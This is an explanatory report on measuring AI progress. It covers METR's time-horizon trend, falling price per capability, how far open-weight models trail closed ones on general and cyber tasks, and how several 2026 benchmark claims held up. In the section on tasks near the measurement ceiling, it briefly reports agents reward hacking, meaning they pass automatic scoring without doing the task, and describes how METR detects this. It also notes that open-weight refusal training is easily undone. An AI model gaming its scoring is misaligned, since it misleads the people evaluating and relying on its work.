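The result depends partly on the unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), accepts that public models alone could show a steady pace apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. An earlier estimate that excluded the newest internal models was 1.7-fold.

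OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14, and the two indexes may not be exactly comparable, so a second acceleration across the whole industry seems less certain than the one in 2024.

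### A Moore's law for AI agents?

Some people call METR's trend a "Moore's law for AI agents", which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Like Moore's law, it follows one quantity that grew exponentially for years, with a regularity that surprised the people who measured it. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that they hadn't expected "such a straight line". AI companies now compete for the longest time horizon, so the chart may influence the progress it measures, much as Moore's law influenced chip makers' plans.

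But Moore counted components, and recounting those on an old chip wouldn't change his trend. METR estimates an ability from a particular set of tasks, so its trend can change when the tasks do. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, although the models hadn't changed.

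The individual estimates are also much less precise than a component count. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about 3.5 doublings, which is 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. The trend across many models is more reliable than any single estimate, so one new score isn't enough to tell whether progress is on schedule.

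The growth rate has also changed. The time horizon on METR's tasks used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, whereas Moore slowed his forecast from a doubling every year to one every two years. "Moore's law for AI agents" fairly describes the exponential growth on METR's tasks, but it wrongly implies a fixed doubling time.

### Half the time isn't good enough

An agent that fails half its tasks needs someone to check everything it does. For this reason METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which comes from the same curve. Setting the probability of success to 0.8 gives

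80% time horizon = h / 4^(1/k)

For Claude Opus 4.5, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the time horizon from 4.9 hours to 49 minutes, a factor of six. The same curve would put its 99% time horizon at about 46 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% figures, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 46-second figure therefore only roughly illustrates how much the time horizon shrinks when users need near-perfect reliability.

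METR replies that the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. The long-run data support this. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled slightly faster than every five months, and the 80% horizon about every five months.

Over shorter periods, the 50% and 80% time horizons can grow at very different rates. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon grew 2.4-fold but the 80% time horizon only 1.4-fold. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be chance. Still, a company that saw only the 50% figures might have expected a much bigger improvement in the work it could leave unchecked than one that saw the 80% figures.

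### When the tasks are too short

The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, too few harder ones remain to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Beyond that point, it would be hard to tell whether the pace was steady, slowing or accelerating.

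Estimates near this ceiling are even less certain because agents sometimes satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such cases with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before deciding whether to change their scores.

Reviewers' decisions about which runs count as cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model passes 60% of its runs on eight-hour tasks, but reviewers decide that a sixth of the passes were cheating. Its success rate falls to 50%, so its time horizon is eight hours. If the reviewers instead accept all the passes, and the model's success rate falls as slowly with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's does, its time horizon is almost 16 hours.

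METR's November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, so it can measure more capable systems. But the researchers have to rely more on estimates of how long the tasks would take experts, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive.

### Test results and real work

Most jobs don't consist of self-contained tasks that can be marked automatically. AI researcher Nathan Witkin, quoted in The Indian Express, called METR's evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless" because of methodological problems. METR agrees that little can be inferred about whole jobs from the chart. Its contractors start each task with no background knowledge, so a two-hour time horizon corresponds to what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the project would probably need less time.

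METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths. It expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In its studies, agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their results were substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. The growth rate may therefore apply more widely than the time horizon in hours.

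OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers actual work inside an AI company. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

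On these figures, the agents' 50% time horizon in October was probably no more than about three hours, less than a tenth of the horizon of a working week reported for METR's tasks. But the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, since they did better on four- to eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. OpenAI cautions that employees may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved.

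In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same company's data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates real progress. He finds that the time horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But Naam's objection is stronger than the usual complaint about absolute levels, because it challenges METR's expectation that real work will follow a similar trend.

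Better results on tests also don't guarantee that people work faster. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. In early 2026, METR estimated that AI tools were speeding developers up by about 20%. This improvement is small compared with the growth in time horizons over the same period.

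The widest gap so far is in tasks that require judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right, which is much easier for code than for the choice of a research question. Without a longer series of results on judgement tasks, nobody can say whether models are improving at them as quickly as at programming.

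## How soon does a new ability become cheap and widely available?

In 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have matched the best closed models about four to seven months after their release. The price of a given level of performance has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year for users who switch to the cheapest suitable model, though a broader price index fell much more slowly. Getting the best available performance has become more expensive.

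### Why safety plans need this rate

Safety planners can use progress at the frontier to estimate when a dangerous ability may first appear, but not when people outside any developer's control will have it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Developers permanently lose these options once they publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone can then copy the model to a private machine, and users can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

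Price also limits how often someone can use an ability. A group that can afford one attempt at a cyberattack is less dangerous than the same group with money for a thousand. Lower prices help defenders too, because they can check more of their software for flaws.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. Epoch AI reported in a review of its 2025 work that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate depends heavily on the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, cites Epoch's underlying study as finding declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

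Token prices can mislead, because newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore estimated the price of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest token prices on offer, which they took from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

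log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

Here logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and t is time in years. The constant c measures how fast the price changes for models with the same score. For example, if c is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of about 5.3 (e^1.67) each year.

The main estimates cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones.

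| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after allowing for cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 times | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 times | too few models | too few models |

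The result for coding comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in price.

The last two columns are meant to separate the effect of better technology from other causes. Any company with suitable hardware can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A fall in that price therefore reflects better technology more than shrinking profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues then divided the fall by the yearly improvement in hardware and attributed the remaining factor of about three to better algorithms, in which they include better training data.

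The exact hardware adjustment makes little difference. The team treated an Epoch estimate as a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs and divided by 1.43, but the title of Epoch's page describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave a gain of about 3.6-fold, and using Epoch's newer estimate of 49% a year would leave about 3.1-fold.

The choice of models matters more. Among all open-weight models, including those that were poor value when they came out, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Cheaper hardware alone would account for a larger drop. The threefold gain is therefore what a careful buyer could get, and someone who ignored price when choosing models would have gained much less.

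Prices also fell fastest for the most demanding level of performance, dropping 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch's study found a similar pattern. If prices for dangerous abilities follow it, a high price when an ability first appears offers little protection a year later.

### Why a cheaper token can mean a dearer task

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a hard question, so each answer costs 1 cent. A newer reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 20,000 tokens, mostly to work through the problem, so each answer costs 4 cents. The cost per answer has quadrupled even though the price per token has fallen by 80%.

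Which model is the better buy depends on how often each one succeeds. If the user can recognise a right answer and keeps trying until one appears, the average cost is

cost per right answer = cost per attempt / success rate

If the older model succeeds 10% of the time and the newer one 80%, a right answer costs 10 cents from the older model and 5 cents from the newer one. On an easier question that the older model gets right half the time, a right answer from it costs only 2 cents, which makes it the better choice. A company can therefore cut its costs by keeping an older model for routine work, even while it pays more for the hardest tasks.

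The price of the best available performance has risen quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark grew 3- to 18-fold a year. The trend rests on only five to seven models per benchmark, but it fits the spread of reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the team held cost constant. On the coding and mathematics benchmarks, higher spending made much less difference.

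In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier argues that the combination of these two trends makes it harder to prepare for new abilities. A model may show a dangerous ability only when testers spend a lot, so a test on a small budget could miss it. The same ability may become affordable soon afterward. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. If the price of that performance fell five- to tenfold a year, it would be between $30 and $120 per puzzle after two years.

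At the same rates, testers can also preview what an ordinary user could afford in two to three years by spending 100 times as much as that user would today. But this wouldn't reveal abilities that need a better model rather than more spending.

### A broader index that fell more slowly

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured prices across the market instead of following the cheapest models. He combined 21,024 listed prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. He then used each month's prices to calculate the average price of a given level of capability.

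From January 2025 to July 2026, this quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% (1.7-fold) a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An index that followed the price of each existing model fell only 7% a year. Providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so nearly all the savings came from new models that were more capable for a similar price.

The index fell unevenly. Two months in 2025 accounted for half the decline, as the archived price lists added new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. In the first seven months of 2026 the index didn't fall. A company that budgeted for a steady yearly saving would have done badly in 2026, unless it had switched to better-value models late.

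A hundredfold fall in price takes two years at tenfold a year, almost three at fivefold, and nine at Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold, a huge difference for anyone planning ahead. Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while an attacker or a careful buyer needs only the cheapest model that can do the job. But this can't explain all of it, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, and that fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Different periods and levels of performance may account for the rest, since the other studies include 2023 or 2024 and found the fastest declines at the highest levels.

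Zhu's index also depends on which benchmarks are used to score capability. He suspected that developers had trained some models on questions from six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Without those six, the ranking of models hardly changed, but his main method estimated a slower fall in price, of about 29% a year.

Evidence on the price of completed tasks is even weaker. Zhu's three series for this price differ on whether it rose or fell, and the one using his main method is consistent with anything from a 77% fall to an 86% rise a year. He applied token counts from the summer of 2026 to earlier months as well, so the series can't show whether a model's token use changed over time. He has withdrawn the per-task result in the paper's first version.

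Zhu also cites a 2026 Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought*, which estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. It tracks the cheapest way to reach each level, even if that means changing the model or the amount of reasoning. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models the report lists as cheapest options, so they neither confirm nor contradict its estimate. The best available estimate is that the lowest cost of completing a benchmark task falls five- to 13-fold a year, but no one has shown that ordinary users' bills for the same work fall that fast.

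### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the ECI, its combined benchmark index, and found the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for errors in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as matching a leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these calculations.

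This test is generous because an open-weight model can pass it while probably still being worse than the closed model. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to exceed the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which the best models take about seven months to gain at the current pace of 14 points a year. The stricter estimate may therefore be closer to what users would notice.

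AISI measured the lag in cyberattack skills separately, in two ways. It first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did worse than a closed model that was released seven months before it and hadn't been the best of its time. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore applies only to the best open-weight model it tested.

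The table combines these results with other estimates by Epoch AI. The figure for furniture assembly, a test of spatial reasoning, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Comparison with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|
| General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| Short cyberattack tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months |
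| Simulated network attack, mid-2026 | almost 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card, 2025 | a year or less |

The estimates don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag has grown slightly since October 2025, when it was three months. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. Both comparisons depend on a few releases, so one strong open-weight model could change either result.

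Some of the biases also work in opposite directions. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The ECI also leaves out models that companies haven't released. Both problems would make the true lag longer than four months. But AISI made no special effort to get the best results from open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

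A short average lag also doesn't guarantee that open-weight models will quickly match an unusually large advance. AISI saw one in April 2026, when the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better at cyber tasks than their predecessors. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match this advance between August and November 2026, but AISI cautions that its results don't predict this.

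One early test came in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the latest frontier models. The April models were only three months old, so this result is compatible with the usual lag. The news site The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop attacks.

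An ability may cost less to use as soon as it reaches open-weight models. AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, on tasks that both models solved every time. A similar comparison gave $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and people who run the open-weight models themselves could pay more or less.

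### Access and performance effects

Someone has to train an open-weight model before others can download it, so the lag also depends on the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues argue that more efficient training allows more developers to reach abilities that only the richest could afford before (an access effect). They argue that it also gives every developer better performance for the same money (a performance effect), so those with the most money can reach new abilities first.

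Suppose the cost of training a model to a given ability falls 4.5-fold a year, which combines threefold software progress with the recent improvement in chips. A developer with a budget of $50 million can then afford an ability that cost a rival $1 billion after

log(1,000 / 50) / log(4.5) ≈ 2 years

That is the access effect, but if the rival keeps spending $1 billion, it gets 20 times as much effective compute as it did two years earlier. The smaller developer has reached the frontier of two years ago but is still as far behind the current one as it was before.

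In practice, leading developers have also been spending more. If the rival's budget grows 3.5-fold a year, in line with the cost of training frontier models, it will have 245 times as much effective compute as the smaller developer after two years. The smaller developer would then need more than three and a half years to reach that level. Greater efficiency can therefore make old abilities widely available while the gap between rich and poor developers grows.

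The measured lags are shorter than the two years in this example. Many open-weight developers have large budgets, and they can learn from published research or distil better models. In data Epoch AI published in May, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5, released almost six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth as much training compute, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Following a leader seems to take much less compute than reaching the same ability independently.

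The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their weights. Most of the leading open-weight models in Epoch's data come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If they stopped publishing their best models, the lag could grow quickly even if training kept getting cheaper.

### How long defenders have to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. They can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without the same safeguards. The performance effect makes this possible, because the richest developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first and can warn others.

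Defenders can't use the whole lag between a closed model's release and the arrival of an open-weight model that matches it. For example, the lag might be four months. If defenders get access to the closed model after one month and software makers then need two months to find and fix the flaws it reveals, their customers have one month left to install the fixes. Large organisations often take longer. A developer could leave more time by giving defenders early access to the model, or by telling them before release what its internal tests have found.

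Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model, since some will find ways around a closed model's safeguards. Before long, most won't need the best open-weight model or special hardware. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, and concluded that new abilities would probably be widely available without restrictions within that time.

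If a defence takes longer to build than a dangerous ability takes to become cheap and widely available, work on the defence has to start before the ability appears. Updating software may take weeks, but replacing old equipment in a hospital or power station can take years. Defenders may keep access to better models than attackers have, but that helps little where installing repairs is the slow part.

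## How often are AI breakthroughs announced, and how many hold up?

Since early 2024, a new model has taken the lead on Epoch AI's capability index about every seven weeks, mostly by small steps along a steady trend. Nobody has measured what share of announced AI breakthroughs hold up. In several prominent cases from 2026, later checks showed that the advance was real but smaller, less certain, or more dependent on human work than the announcement suggested.

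News reports use the word "breakthrough" for at least four different events. A model sets a record when it beats the previous best score by any margin. It makes a jump when it improves much more than expected from the trend. A result is confirmed once people outside the company have checked it, and a system is available once ordinary customers can use it. These events often happen months apart, and some announced systems only ever set a record.

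### A new leader every seven weeks

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Those 17 led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

Frequent records don't require frequent breakthroughs. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in seven weeks that comes to

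14 × 7/52 ≈ 1.9 points

If developers release strong models often enough, a perfectly steady trend will produce a new record of about two points every seven weeks. The scores in Epoch's data from GPT-5 onward fit this pattern well.

| New leader | Release | ECI score | Gain over previous leader | Days since previous leader's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 61 |
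| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | 3.0 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.3 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 1.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | 2.1 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 3.4 | 49 |

The average gain was 1.9 points. Five of these six leaders came from OpenAI, so for much of this period the company was overtaking its own models.

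Gains this small are within the margin of error. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158.4 to 170.3, but Epoch counts any increase in the central estimate as a change of leader. It also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, which can undo a record. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and ProPakistani reported that it had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch's later data, GPT-5.5 Pro led again by 0.3 points. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, there would be fewer leaders, and several would have held the lead longer.

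### How rare are large jumps?

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies, to judge how likely one is in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / past yearly gain − years since old record

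Suppose records have risen by an average of two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800 units five years after the last record of 600. The gain of 200 units would normally take 100 years but took five, so the machine arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It called a jump robust if, in its judgement, the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

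The group examined 38 trends from 21 case studies, ranging from bridge spans to the price of books. It found 88 jumps, across 20 of the trends, that each equaled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Only 14 of the jumps, in 12 trends, were both large and robust, and ten events caused them. One was the atomic bomb, whose energy per kilogram was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend for earlier explosives.

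AI Impacts chose technologies because they seemed likely to have had such a jump, so its count of 12 trends out of 38 overstates how common these jumps are. The group treats its result as a loose upper bound. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in these trends and contributed 14% of the total progress.

The study included two AI trends, the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in the ImageNet competition, which AlexNet won in 2012. Neither trend contained a jump of even ten years. The ImageNet competition had only two years of earlier results, so its trend was weak evidence of what to expect in 2012.

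A breakthrough can also transform one measure and barely affect another. The atomic bomb doesn't seem to have clearly improved the cost-effectiveness of explosives, and penicillin didn't put the decline in American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of its trend. In a few cases, a jump was followed by faster progress. After a new superconducting material appeared in 1987, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. A lasting change like that could matter more for planning than the jump itself.

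The ten-year criterion is of little use for today's AI, because the field moves too fast. At 14 points a year, a model would have to score 140 points above the ECI trend to be ten years early, and the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro was about 36 points. The same formula still works on a smaller scale. GPT-5.5 Pro gained 3.4 points in 49 days, which makes it

3.4/14 − 49/365 ≈ 0.11 years

early, or about 40 days. That is the largest gain in the table, and it could easily be measurement error.

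### From launch to saturation in months

Single benchmarks give a more dramatic picture. The table tracks three designed to be hard for AI. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Later score | Time between |
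|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 98% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | below 10% | 90.4% (July 2026) | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) | less than 6 months |

The launch score for FrontierMath comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology site QbitAI, and OpenAI reported the 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. Epoch has since declared Tier 4 saturated, so it can no longer be used to rank the best models.

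*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) reports the launch score for the benchmark of the same name. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, rather than measuring the percentage of games won, so a model that finishes a game by trying everything gets little credit.

ARC Prize, the foundation that designs the ARC-AGI tests, had expected this one to keep AI behind people for longer than it did, because even a model that solved the games might need far more exploration than a person would. In the better of Astra's two test set-ups, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

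AI models can reach high scores on a benchmark quickly without a jump in capabilities, because scores rise steeply on any test whose questions are about equally hard. Developers can also train for a test's format once they have seen it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became public.

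Opus 5's improvement over Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 did well on a game with familiar mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. The designer of Witness thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credits stronger reasoning, and both explanations may be right.

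### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score and also reports a score of 62.7% for the same model with a different harness (the software around the model).

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model has to select which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long conversations so they fit in memory.

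| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders had described the same effect five weeks earlier. They explain that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every action. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. With both problems fixed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

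That gain came with no change to the model, so anyone who compares scores from different harnesses can mistake a better set-up for a better model. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold difference. The July announcement could similarly mislead readers into ranking Sol above Opus 5. Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from a separate, semi-private set, on which Sol had done worse than on the public games.

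Any customer can switch on the features behind the higher score, so it isn't a trick. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings open to all users but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. An earlier test reported by The Decoder shows the problem with such harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

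OpenAI used the result to announce the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world situations.

Astra's gains looked smaller on broader tests. The Next Web reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Astra improved on some tests and got worse on others, including banking support and scientific programming. Artificial Analysis soon rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the new version.

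Epoch AI gave Astra an ECI score of 167. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.3 about 19 weeks earlier, and at a rate of 14 points a year, the best score would have reached 166.4 by the time of Astra's result. Astra was therefore almost exactly on trend on the ECI, even though it set a striking record on ARC-AGI-3.

The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five of its figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of made-up answers, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Two Stanford researchers suspect "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, considers last-minute changes normal but wants companies to explain them.

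### When the test is wrong

Independent confirmation of a score means little if the test is faulty. Companies long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to advertise their models' coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

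That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Because the two faults have opposite effects, nobody can say what a small gain near the top of the scale meant. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

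The faulty problems affect not only old press releases but also other estimates that researchers base on the same scores. For example, they add to the uncertainty in Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' estimate of how fast the price of coding ability falls.

### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Claims should be easier to check in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. A day later it withdrew three. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised another 14 to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and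 citations.

In total, someone had found a problem in 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) by mid-October. This is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because specialists hadn't yet checked most of the collection.

About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to turn out correct or fixable. He is more worried about the other 58%, where he expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

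When a proof is written in Lean, a computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as coded, but people still have to check that the code matches the paper. OpenAI's best-known result is an example of how this can go wrong. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

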